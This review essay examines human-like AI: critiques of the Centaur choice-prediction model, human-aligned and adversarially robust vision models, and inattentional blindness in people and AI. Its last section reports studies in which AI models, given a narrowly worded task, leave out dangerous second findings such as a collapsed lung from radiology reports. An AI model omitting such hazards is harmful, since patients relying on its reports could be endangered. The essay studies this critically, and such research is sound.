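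In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tried to show that these results are easy to match. They gave five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, a file describing the rewards in the two-step task. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 at predicting people's choices, not far from Centaur's 0.51.

However, the file listed which aliens would pay out on the current trial, which the human participants did not know. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, the two models they retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing. They deserve credit for running this control, but its result removes most of the support for their claim that ordinary models can match Centaur's fit.

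Their brain comparison has a similar weakness. They showed the models a sample pattern of activity across 14 brain regions and asked for a new pattern at each decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro's patterns had an average correlation of 0.93 with the human ones, while Centaur's correlation peaked at about 0.37 in the original study. But Centaur's score depended on following the rises and falls within each region, whereas a model in the new test can score highly by copying the sample every time if some regions are always more active than others. Da Pelo and colleagues accept that copying may explain part of their result, and they don't treat the two figures as comparable. Their experiment is still a useful warning that a model may need to do very little to correlate highly with brain data.

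### Whether Centaur uses the task or only the choices

Many people's choices follow patterns that have little to do with the task, such as a tendency to repeat their last answer or to alternate. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated these patterns from the rest of the text. They found that Centaur could beat the existing models when it saw only past choices and not the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when it didn't see the choice history. They conclude that Centaur may have learned a shortcut that doesn't depend on the task.

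Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text in three ways: they deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. In one of their four tasks, participants pressed I to plant a tree or J to reject it, and learned from points which trees grew well in which garden.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the existing models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two of the four when it was given only the choices. Its predictions were significantly worse than with the full text in every case, so the missing text made some difference. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

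Centaur's failure to obey the order to output J is less revealing than it sounds, because Liu and Ding measured the probability Centaur gave to choices that people had already made under the original instructions. The text therefore showed a participant who kept pressing I despite the order. A sensible reader asked to guess this participant's next choice would soon ignore the order too. Ignoring it is a fault in a model meant to follow instructions, but it may be the right way to predict this participant.

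Deleting the instructions also leaves plenty of information, since each trial still described the tree, the choice and the points. The version with only the choices is the best evidence of a shortcut, but Liu and Ding had picked the four tasks on which Centaur did best, so the existing models may have been unusually easy to beat.

Oh and Gobet examined the shortcut more thoroughly, using about thirty experiments and their own smaller models. They kept the layout of each session and the person's choices, but replaced the details of what the person saw and received with placeholders. This removed 75.7 percent of the models' gain from training and left them worse than chance. Shuffling the order of trials in two experiments made no difference where the trials were independent, but it did where a person's earlier answers determined what came next.

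This is good evidence that such models use the content of an experiment as well as past choices. The drop may overstate how much they use the content, because a model that has never seen placeholders could do badly just because the text looks strange. The result is also compatible with Xie and Zhu's, since past choices may be enough in a few tasks and far from enough in most. It comes from smaller models trained on the same data, so Centaur itself may rely on past choices more than they do.

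### Producing choices instead of predicting them

In all of these tests, the model receives the person's actual earlier choices before it makes each new prediction. Simulating a participant is much harder, because the model has no real person's choices to follow and must build on its own.

Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left machine pays out 80 percent of the time and the right one 20 percent, until the odds swap after trial 50. The person chooses left for the first 55 trials, realises that something has changed, and chooses right from then on. Given the person's previous choices at each trial, a model that always repeats the last choice predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, missing only the switch. But if the model plays by itself, starting on the left, it chooses left all 100 times. On average, it would win about 50 times and the person 77, and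 it shows none of the learning that the experiment was designed to study. Adding occasional random switches would hardly help, because they would not depend on the rewards.

Namazova and colleagues use a model like this to explain why good prediction doesn't guarantee good simulation, and then report that Centaur has a similar problem. They ran it on its own choices in three tasks. In the slot-machine task with a swap, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never changed machine. The original Llama predicted individual choices less well but switched more convincingly. (The comparison data for this task came from a standard learning model rather than from people, although people and animals do normally switch within several trials.)

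In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101, participants must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and then notice when the rule changes. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones far more often than people do. A model built for this test predicted and simulated people's choices better than Centaur did.

The third task, the horizon task, is harder to judge because Binz and colleagues also simulated it and reached a different conclusion. Participants see a few results from two slot machines and then get either one free choice or six. People with six choices more often try the machine that looks worse, since they'll have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur won about as much as people did (54.12 points on average, against 52.78) and explored unfamiliar machines to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found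 that its behaviour did not change with the number of free choices the way people's does.

Part of the disagreement may come from the statistics the researchers chose. Two players can win the same amount even if only one considers how many turns remain. But Binz and colleagues also reported human-like exploration, and nobody has shown how to reconcile that with the later result. In their simulation of the two-step task, Centaur's runs included planners, non-planners and mixtures of the two, much as a group of people would. So Centaur sometimes behaves like people by itself, but researchers can't assume it will in a new experiment.

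### Using simulated participants to look for theories

The closest thing to a reply from Centaur's makers is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, September 2026). Three of Centaur's authors co-wrote it, and Strittmatter had also worked on the critical study by Namazova and colleagues. Jagadish and colleagues accept that Centaur differs from people in some respects, but argue that an imperfect simulator can still help researchers find theories that hold for people.

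The researchers used an automated system in which AI agents invent theories, design experiments to choose between them, and rewrite whichever theory does worse. Centaur simulated the participants, who chose between two products using up to five clues of differing reliability. The system started from two simple theories. In Take-The-Best, people decide using the most reliable clue that distinguishes the products and ignore the rest. In Tallying, they choose the product favoured by more clues. After 25 rounds, the system had produced two new theories, which the researchers tested in ten experiments with real people.

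| Theory | Mean squared error on people's choices |
|---|---|
| Tallying | 0.161 |
| Take-The-Best | 0.110 |
| Second theory found with Centaur | 0.034 |
| Best theory found with Centaur | 0.021 |
| Theories found with real people | 0.018 |

In the best theory found with Centaur, people go through the clues from most to least reliable and stop if one difference stands out enough. If none does, they add up all the clues, giving more weight to the reliable ones. The theory's error was 0.021, which means its predictions of the share of people choosing a product were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with about 33 for Take-The-Best. The theories found with real people did slightly better, but they had an advantage because the system had derived them from these same ten experiments.

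According to Jagadish and colleagues, the search succeeded because it requires little of Centaur. To help choose between two theories, a simulator only has to be accurate about the behaviour on which they disagree. Suppose one theory predicts that 80 percent of people will pick a product and the other predicts 30 percent. If the true figure is 75 percent, a simulator that produces 65 percent still leads to the right choice.

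The argument is fair, and the test on real people gives it some support. But the task avoided most of Centaur's known weaknesses. Participants got no feedback, the trials were independent of one another, and Psych-101 already contained a simpler version of the task. The two starting theories were also easy to improve on, since neither weights the clues by their reliability and adds them up. The researchers ran the search only once. They recommend switching to human participants when the theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from Centaur's training data.

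Others would use simulated participants more widely. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes how researchers might ask a model like Centaur to act as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits doing a particular planning task. It adds that researchers must keep checking any simulator against human data. This limits how much human testing a simulator could replace, because researchers would need the most human data in unfamiliar experiments, where a simulator would be most useful.

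### Prediction and explanation

Jeffrey Bowers, who led the critique of Brain-Score, has made a similar case against Centaur. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), he and his colleagues call Psych-101 a valuable resource but argue that nobody has put Centaur through severe tests, meaning ones it would probably fail if it worked differently from people. They also object that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human thinking, and that it would offer little insight into the mind even if it behaved like a person.

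Their examples of missing limits include digit recall and reaction times. Centaur can repeat far more digits than a person could remember, and it can give reaction times faster than any person's. (It produces only text, so a reaction time here is presumably a number in its answer rather than a delay that anyone timed.)

The digit result follows from Centaur's design. Da Pelo and colleagues note that people can hold about three or four items in working memory and forget them unless they keep them in mind, while Centaur can look back over the whole session without forgetting anything. This difference may not harm Centaur's predictions of people's choices when their mistakes are already in the text, but it matters a great deal in a theory of memory, which has to explain why people forget.

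Da Pelo and colleagues also make a weaker criticism, that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning in the two-step task. They treat behaviour that looks like planning as mere imitation because it emerges from the network's ordinary processing, but they didn't examine what that processing does. A network could carry out the steps of a plan without a component designed for planning.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. It argues that the method would work on almost any data with some regularity, whether or not they came from people. Binz and colleagues report a study where participants predicted moves in simple economic games. Centaur was right 64 percent of the time about human players but only 35 percent about artificial players with matched statistics, and people had also done worse on the artificial players.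 This suggests that Centaur absorbed something specifically human from its data, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the same training on records of artificial players would presumably have produced an equally good model of them.

Some of this criticism targets a stronger claim than the paper makes. Binz and colleagues say they have yet to turn Centaur into a unified theory, and they give one example of how it might help. In the experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them positively, and some experts were more reliable than others. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie.

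They turned this into a formula and measured its fit with AIC, a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so people's choices had a good deal of regularity that the formula missed. The researchers then looked at the ten choices where Centaur had the greatest advantage and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Reliability evidently mattered even without a tie, so the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which scored 71.7.

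This is one experiment with fewer than 100 participants, but it partly answers the complaint that Centaur offers no insight. The insight is in the final formula, which has two adjustable numbers and which anyone can read, test and dispute. The researchers used Centaur to find the choices that their first formula had wrongly treated as random.

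## Whether human-like vision models are more robust

Training on human choices made Centaur better at predicting people. Some researchers train vision models on human judgements in the hope that the models will instead make fewer mistakes. People can recognise a dog of a breed they have never seen, and a model that grouped things the way people do might be able to as well.

A model is robust if it keeps giving the right answers when its inputs change. The change may be a distribution shift, such as new breeds of dog, or an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image slightly to make the model err. A model may be robust to one but not the other.

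To test whether human-likeness improves robustness, researchers can make a model more human-like and see whether it becomes more robust, or check whether, among existing models, the more human-like ones are also more robust. Changing a model usually gives better evidence, because existing models differ in size, training data and much else, and any of these could affect both human-likeness and robustness. But it is hard to change only one thing about a model.

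### Tuning models with AligNet

The largest attempt to change models in this way is AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025 as *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They started from the observation that networks often group things by appearance. For example, a standard classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, whereas people group lizards with other animals.

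The obvious remedy is to train networks directly on the 4.7 million odd-one-out choices in THINGS, but this backfired. In almost all cases it made the two networks tested worse at learning new categories than they had been before. The networks had adapted too closely to the particular choices in the data. The AligNet team therefore used the human choices to build a teacher, which could label as many new pictures as they wanted:

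1. They took SigLIP, a large network trained to match images with text, and fitted a linear transformation of its representations to the human choices. Its agreement with people on test triplets rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent, against a noise ceiling of 66.7 percent.
2. They used this teacher to sort the photographs in ImageNet into 500 clusters. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
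3. For each triplet, the teacher gave a probability to each of the three possible answers.
4. They tuned other networks, the students, to give similar probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The students learned from the teacher's uncertainty as well as its most probable answer. Suppose the teacher gives the three answers probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and a student gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The training penalty is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the answers, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* is the student's. In this example it is 0.36. If the student's probabilities change to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.03.

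To test the students, the team collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Before tuning, the students agreed with the majority choice on 36 to 57 percent of triplets from broadly different categories. After tuning, they agreed on 66 to 69 percent, compared with 62 percent for a single person. The students also became less certain about triplets that people took longer to answer. On the broad triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

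### Effects on accuracy

The team then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its representations, once before AligNet tuning and once after.

| Test | What makes it hard | Effect of AligNet |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot learning | Only one labelled example per category | Better in 32 of 40 cases |
| BREEDS | The test uses different subtypes, such as poodles after training on Dalmatians | Better for all models |
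| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong | Better for all the main models, by up to 9.5 percentage points |
| ImageNet-C | Blur, noise and other damage | 1.8 points better on average, but SigLIP models slightly worse |
| ImageNet-R | Drawings, sculptures and other renditions | 1.4 points better on average, but SigLIP models slightly worse |

These gains are useful, especially since the training did not include most of the tasks, but they may be smaller for stronger models. SigLIP2, a newer network that started with better scores, gained less on most tests. On variants of ImageNet, such as the last three in the table, the effect was negligible or harmful.

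None of these tests used deliberate attacks. Researchers often call the pictures in ImageNet-A "natural adversarial examples", but they are difficult photographs that nobody altered to fool a network. Doing better on them doesn't show that a model would resist someone trying to make it fail.

Training can make a network better at recognizing drawings and sculptures but worse on ImageNet-A. The AligNet team compared their results with another group's figures for the same type of network, a vision transformer. An ordinary version got 11.3 percent of ImageNet-A right, and AligNet's version got 15.2 percent. A version with adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand deliberate alterations, got 8.8 percent. On the drawings and sculptures, adversarial training did best, with 50.7 percent against 40.2 for AligNet and 32.8 for the ordinary network.

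### How much the human judgements contributed

A student trained with AligNet learns human-like similarities, but it also copies a large and capable teacher, which might help by itself. To separate these effects, the AligNet team repeated the tuning with a teacher they had not fitted to human choices.

| Agreement with people on broad triplets | Before tuning | Teacher without human data | Teacher fitted to human data |
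|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (trained on labels) | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| DINOv2 (trained without labels) | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B (trained on images with text) | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

The human data clearly mattered for agreement with people, but they mattered much less for one-shot learning, where the teacher without human data produced most of the gain. Students of the teacher fitted to human data did better in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, and about 55 would be expected if the fitting made no difference. The advantage was small but statistically significant. Human-likeness therefore seems to help a model learn from one example, but much less than comparing models before and after AligNet suggests.

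The human data may matter more for BREEDS, where some student models did better than their teacher, and the teacher itself improved when the team tuned it on its own labels. The team considers this suggestive evidence that the human part of the data helped.

However, BREEDS is also unusually close to what AligNet teaches. It tests whether a network can put unfamiliar subtypes into broader categories, and AligNet trains networks to keep such categories together. A network trained from random weights on AligNet alone matched the pretrained students on two of the four BREEDS tests, yet its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27 percent, compared with 56 percent for a SigLIP network of the same size. A gain on BREEDS may therefore be weak evidence that a network will handle fog or a dirty lens better.

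The team acknowledges that AligNet does not account for context, and that people's judgements may vary between individuals and cultures. They think perfect agreement with human judgement may not always be desirable, because human judgement has flaws.

Other researchers change what a network sees rather than how it judges similarity. Babies start with blurry vision and poor colour, and *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks rely more on shape when their training images follow a similar progression. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) found that combining such training with smoothly changing video made networks more robust to damaged images. But a network trained on blurry images might handle blur better whether or not it has become more human-like in general.

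### A U-shaped curve

Before AligNet, most of the evidence came from comparing existing models. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, by Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths, compared 491 networks with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. It found a U-shaped curve, in which the networks most and least aligned with human judgements learned best from few examples.

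Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted the curve from information theory. Imagine that Alice can see a new object and Bob can't. Alice tells Bob where it belongs by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the cat than to the car?" If Bob organises objects differently, some of the answers will be wrong from Bob's point of view. If a fraction ε of them are wrong, each answer carries

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

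bits of useful information. With no wrong answers this is 1 bit. With 10 percent wrong it is 0.53, so Bob needs almost twice as many answers. With half of them wrong it is 0, because Bob might as well toss a coin. But with 90 percent wrong it is 0.53 again, since Bob can reverse every answer.

In the theory, the bottom of the U is at 50 percent agreement, where the two systems are unrelated. A network at the low end of agreement would have to be systematically opposite to people, judging that a cat is more like a car than like a dog. The experiment instead measured how far each network was from the average of the 491 networks, which need not be near 50 percent agreement. The U in the data may therefore not be the one the theory predicts.

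The least human-like models may have done well because of how they were trained. All the networks in one family, BEiT, had very low agreement with people and learned well from few examples. BEiT's training method could have caused both, in which case the low agreement did not itself help the models learn.

The same pattern appeared on difficult images. The five networks whose similarities correlated best with people's averaged 59.9 percent on ImageNet-A, the five nearest the average got 10.3 percent, and the five lowest got 30.9 percent. These differences are striking, but the groups are small. Across all 491 networks, after controlling for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, likeness to people correlated only about 0.15 to 0.24 with accuracy on ImageNet-A, renditions and sketches. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that likeness is often sufficient for robustness but not necessary.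 The data support "not necessary", since some models unlike people did well, but correlations this small don't justify "often sufficient".

### Brain-Score and deliberate attacks

A larger set of tests, this time with deliberate attacks, had less encouraging results. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) took 118 models from Brain-Score, along with their results on 106 benchmarks, and ran a standard suite of automated attacks on each model. These attacks look for small changes to an image that make the model mislabel it. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still labels correctly under attack.

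They averaged the benchmarks in three groups and asked how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average could explain.

| Group of benchmarks | Most variance explained | Where the relation was significant |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with brain recordings | 13% | At all three attack strengths |
| Agreement with human behaviour | 7.1% | At the weakest strength only |
| Engineering tests, such as accuracy on distorted images | 27% | At the two weaker strengths |

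A model's average brain score explained at most 13 percent of the variation. The engineering tests explained more, though they involve no direct comparison with a brain or a person.

The averages also hid large differences between benchmarks. Scores on many of the behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy under the two stronger attacks, so models that behaved more like people on those tests tended to be easier to fool. Hoak and colleagues found this surprising. One possible reason is that adversarial training makes a network harder to fool but often reduces its accuracy on ordinary images, which could lower its behavioural scores.

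The benchmarks that best predicted robustness were tests of shape and texture, including some with pictures like the cat with elephant skin. The tests with conflicting cues give a higher score for choosing the shape, so the models that preferred shape tended to be more robust. The paper's conclusion is easy to misread as saying the opposite, because it describes these as tests of a preference for texture over shape. Chance is a poor explanation for why the top six benchmarks all involve texture, although a few of the 106 would correlate well with robustness by chance.

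### Why the survey is hard to interpret

The attacks were very weak. An image stores brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, and the strongest attack could change each value by at most 1. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, allows changes of up to 4 on the same kind of image. Hoak and colleagues chose small changes because larger ones would have reduced many models' accuracy to nearly zero, leaving nothing to compare. Their results therefore mostly show which models resist very slight changes, and the ranking could be different under a stronger attack.

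Many models were also missing from the survey. Brain-Score had results for 434, but only 197 were publicly available, and 72 of those would not load or did not suit the test. Hoak and colleagues dropped another seven, the VOne networks, because the attack software could not run on them. The first stage of these networks imitates the brain area V1, and earlier work had found them to be more robust. Hoak and colleagues suspect that the earlier attacks were too weak to reveal the networks' weaknesses. But if the networks really are robust, the survey left out some of its best evidence that imitating the brain helps.

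A more serious problem is that the 118 models differ in how they were trained. The list includes several networks with adversarial training and several that learned from repainted photographs, which increase a network's preference for shape. A small group like this can create a correlation by itself. Take some invented numbers:

| Group | Number of models | Average shape score | Average robust accuracy |
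|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90 | 0.3 | 10% |
| Adversarial training | 10 | 0.5 | 50% |

Suppose shape scores and robust accuracy vary within each group, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 5 points respectively, but are unrelated within each group. Across all 100 models, the shape score would still explain about 23 percent of the variance in robust accuracy. Yet training an ordinary model to prefer shape might not make it any harder to attack.

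Differences in training can also do the reverse and hide a real effect. Hoak and colleagues analysed all 118 models together, so we can't tell from their figures which of these happened. A shape score is also an imperfect measure of what a network does. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* reports that networks trained on repainted images scored highly on shape preference but were poor at finding abstract shapes in natural scenes.

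### Where an attack changes the picture

A model could be hard to fool and still fail in ways that no person would. To measure this, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, attacked 283 networks and recorded each network's tolerance, meaning the size of the smallest alteration they could find that changed its answer. They also recorded whether the alteration fell on the parts of the picture that people had marked as important, such as a monkey's face.

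They argue that the location matters because an attack that has to distort the monkey's face is easier for people to notice and may also confuse them. An attack on the leaves behind the monkey can be just as effective against the network without affecting people.

Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tolerated larger alterations (a rank correlation of 0.70), but the successful attacks on them were less closely matched to the parts people had marked as important (−0.53). The match was −0.15 for the most accurate network, which got 89.6 percent of ImageNet right, and 0.38 for MixNet-L, which got 79.0 percent.

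Linsley and colleagues also trained some networks with the neural harmonizer, a method that penalizes a network when the parts of a picture that most affect its answer differ from the parts that people marked. These networks tolerated larger alterations, and successful attacks on them changed parts of the picture that matched people's markings more closely than attacks on any other network did.

The second result is close to what the training rewarded, because the attacks change the pixels that most affect the answer, and the harmonizer had taught the networks to rely most on the important parts of the object. The gain in tolerance is more informative, because the training did not directly reward it. A harmonized ResNet-50 had a tolerance of 14.69, against 23.95 for one with adversarial training, but was 14 percent more accurate on ordinary pictures. These attacks searched only briefly, though,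 and as the VOne networks showed, a model may look robust until someone tries a stronger attack. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that making a network more human-like can help it resist deliberate alterations.

### Robust models that don't see as people do

If robustness required human-like vision, the most robust models should categorise pictures much as people do. Training for robustness seems to bring networks somewhat closer to people. In 2020 Tal Golan and colleagues made simple images on which an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one disagreed, and people tended to side with the adversarially trained network. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made a network's metamers easier for people to recognise.

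Making vision models more robust doesn't make them categorize images fully as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of them disagreed. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

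Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The majority choice among the other participants matched a person's choice about 86 percent of the time. The design almost guarantees the classifiers' low scores. Whichever label a person chooses, one of the two classifiers matches it and the other doesn't, so the four must average about 50 percent. The results do show that people didn't agree with any one of the four much more than the others.

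A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, they matched people 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent for people matching one another. Reznik and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure robustness and human-likeness separately. Agreement would surely be higher on ordinary photographs, but unusual pictures like these are where a robust model should behave sensibly.

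Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a geometric reason to expect both a link between human-likeness and robustness and a remaining gap. They consider all the images that a network confidently labels as a cat, including many that look like noise to people, and estimate how many independent directions those images vary in. One of their measures is the effective dimensionality that Avitan and Golan used. For small colour pictures of 3,072 numbers, an ordinary network's "cat" images varied in about 3,060 directions, compared with about 10 or 20 for real photographs of cats, depending on the measure.

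If a network's "cat" region spreads in nearly every direction, it is close to almost every image, just as a cloud filling a room is closer to most points in the room than a piece of string would be. Any photograph of a dog then lies near the region, and a small alteration is enough to make the network classify it as a cat. In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions the region spanned rose from a few to all 3,072.

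Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust, as this account predicts. Even the most robust were far from the figure for real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues think networks can't become fully robust until this gap closes. But their human figure comes only from photographs, and people also recognise cats in cartoons, sketches and grainy pictures, so the true gap may be smaller. The 18 networks also had different training, so this is again a comparison of existing models.

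### What human-likeness can cost

Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn, based on the U-shaped curve, that making a model more human-like could damage it if it ends up in the middle of the range of agreement. They suggest that where high agreement is impractical, it may be better not to aim for any. But the curve compares different models, so it doesn't show what happens to one model as it changes. In AligNet, the ViT-L network started with the lowest agreement on broad triplets and finished with the highest, and larger classifiers like it gained more accuracy from the tuning than smaller ones.

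Human-likeness would be a poor goal for some tasks even if it had no drawbacks elsewhere. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention protein folding and drug design, where human intuitions about similarity are of little use and a model should rely on physics.

There is some evidence that tuning vision-language models to respond like people reduces their general ability. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tuned three sizes of Qwen3-VL on human odd-one-out choices. For each set of three, they estimated which property, such as being metallic, had most influenced people's choices, and had another language model write an explanation based on it. The Qwen models learned to produce the explanation and then the choice. After tuning, they agreed with people 56 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 52 to 55 percent for the original models when told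 to reason step by step.

E and colleagues then tested general ability with MMBench, which covers a broad range of questions about images, and MMMU, which has harder questions from many academic subjects.

| Model | MMBench before | MMBench after | MMMU before | MMMU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 82.96% | 81.39% | 48.44% | 51.56% |
| 8 billion | 83.91% | 83.86% | 50.67% | 54.22% |
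| 30 billion | 87.44% | 83.86% | 53.22% | 57.56% |

The paper describes the lower MMBench scores as a slight "alignment tax". The results look more like a trade-off, since every model lost points on MMBench and gained points on the other test. The largest model lost 3.6 points and gained 4.3, while the mid-sized model lost almost nothing.

The human judgements may not have caused either change. To preserve the models' other skills, E and colleagues mixed 80,000 odd-one-out examples with 228,000 general ones, such as describing pictures and spotting differences between them. Those general examples could have raised the MMMU scores, lowered the MMBench scores, or both. Tuning another copy of each model on the general examples alone would show how much of each change came from the human judgements.

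## Hazards that people and models both overlook

A model that saw exactly as people do would also miss the same things. For example, people concentrating on a task often fail to notice something unexpected in plain view, a well-known weakness called inattentional blindness.

### The gorilla experiments

Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, showed people a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black. Each person silently counted one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an open umbrella or in a gorilla suit walked through the players for five seconds. The experimenters then asked increasingly specific questions, ending with whether the person had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen. Of the 192 people whose answers they analysed, 46 percent had missed the woman.

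In half of the videos, everyone looked partly transparent because the researchers had filmed the two teams and the intruder separately and overlaid the films. But even in the ordinary videos, 33 percent of people missed the intruder. People missed it more often when they had to count bounced and aerial passes separately (55 percent) than when they kept a single count (36 percent). Among those counting the white team's passes, 73 percent missed the black gorilla suit, compared with 42 percent of those counting the black team's passes.

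According to Brigham and Women's Hospital, 24 radiologists in a 2013 study by Drew, Võ and Wolfe searched five lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times larger than the average nodule. Eighty-three percent of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it.

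Doctors miss real abnormalities in similar circumstances. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one lesion in 55.5 patients on average. Hults and colleagues warn that many such misses may not strictly be inattentional blindness, which requires the object to be completely unexpected.

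### Models that leave out a second finding

AI models can also omit a hazard because of the task they are given. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung that can stop the heart). Four models read each case under three different instructions: to work up the nodule in detail, to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, or to report everything clinically significant. Under the third instruction, all four mentioned the dangerous finding in almost every case.

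Shin also made 48 pictures from 12 chest images by adding a yellow star or a faint disc in one of two positions. The models either counted the ribs or described everything in the picture, including anything unexpected.

| Model | Mentioned the dangerous finding in a nodule work-up | Mentioned it when told to report only the nodule | Mentioned the star while counting ribs | Mentioned the star when describing everything |
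|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | 50% | 79% |

The zeros in the third column are unsurprising because the models followed their instructions. The work-up results are more worrying because the instruction there did not forbid a warning.

Three larger models then read 24 of the text cases. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, but it often reached its output limit before answering, leaving only 9 usable comparisons for the work-up and 21 for the stricter instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the finding in at most 9 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 percent, and in 96 percent even when told that any such mention would count as a failure. Newer models could fall anywhere in that range.

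As one control, Shin used the open instruction to show that a model could report the hazard in the same case or picture. When the pictures contained no star or disc, the models never claimed to see one while counting ribs, although GPT-4o did 36 percent of the time when asked to describe everything. The models completed the assigned nodule work-up in 91 percent of cases overall.

The study has weaknesses too. Two language models, rather than doctors, judged the answers, and a star on a lung is a poor substitute for a real second disease. Two of the 12 images were duplicates of others, one was a labelled anatomical drawing and one was a photograph of X-ray equipment. Leaving these images out barely changed the largest gaps.

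The models omitted less in a further 36 text cases about driving. When asked for the status of the vehicle ahead, they still mentioned a separate hazard, such as a child entering the road, in 58 to 97 percent of cases. People can miss such hazards even when looking for them. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues in which people looked at road scenes for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive. Ten percent did not report a child running toward the road, and more than half did not report an adult or child standing beside it.

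### Similar omissions with different causes

Shin argues that the models behave like people, but probably for a different reason. The usual explanation is that people miss the gorilla because counting uses up their limited attention. Shin thinks the models' instructions narrow what they write rather than what they can detect.

As evidence of the likeness, Shin points out that about half of ordinary observers and 83 percent of radiologists missed the gorilla, while the models omitted the star in 46 to 100 percent of rib-counting trials. The overlap means little because the share of people who missed the intruder ranged from 0 to 92 percent across versions of Simons and Chabris's experiment, and ranges this wide are very likely to overlap.

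The two experiments also differ in that Simons and Chabris asked people directly whether they had seen a gorilla, whereas Shin checked whether a model mentioned the star without being asked. If Simons and Chabris had collected only the pass counts, no answer would have mentioned the gorilla, even those from people who saw it. A closer comparison would be to ask the model, after it counts the ribs, whether the picture contained anything odd.

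Shin anticipates the objection that the models are only following instructions and replies that the people in the gorilla experiment were following instructions too. That is a fair point about what triggers the omission, but it doesn't show that not mentioning something is the same as not noticing it.

Better evidence that the causes differ comes from Shin, who varied the number of questions about the nodule. With one question, the models almost stopped mentioning the dangerous finding. With three, Haiku mentioned it in 88 percent of cases, while the OpenAI models still never did. Haiku therefore did better with more to do, whereas people missed the gorilla more often when the counting was harder. By Marr's reasoning, these different responses to a heavier load suggest different procedures. Answers to a single question were also short, averaging 189 characters against 1,770 with the open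 instruction, which fits Shin's explanation. But the OpenAI models still omitted the finding in longer answers, so length can't be the whole cause.

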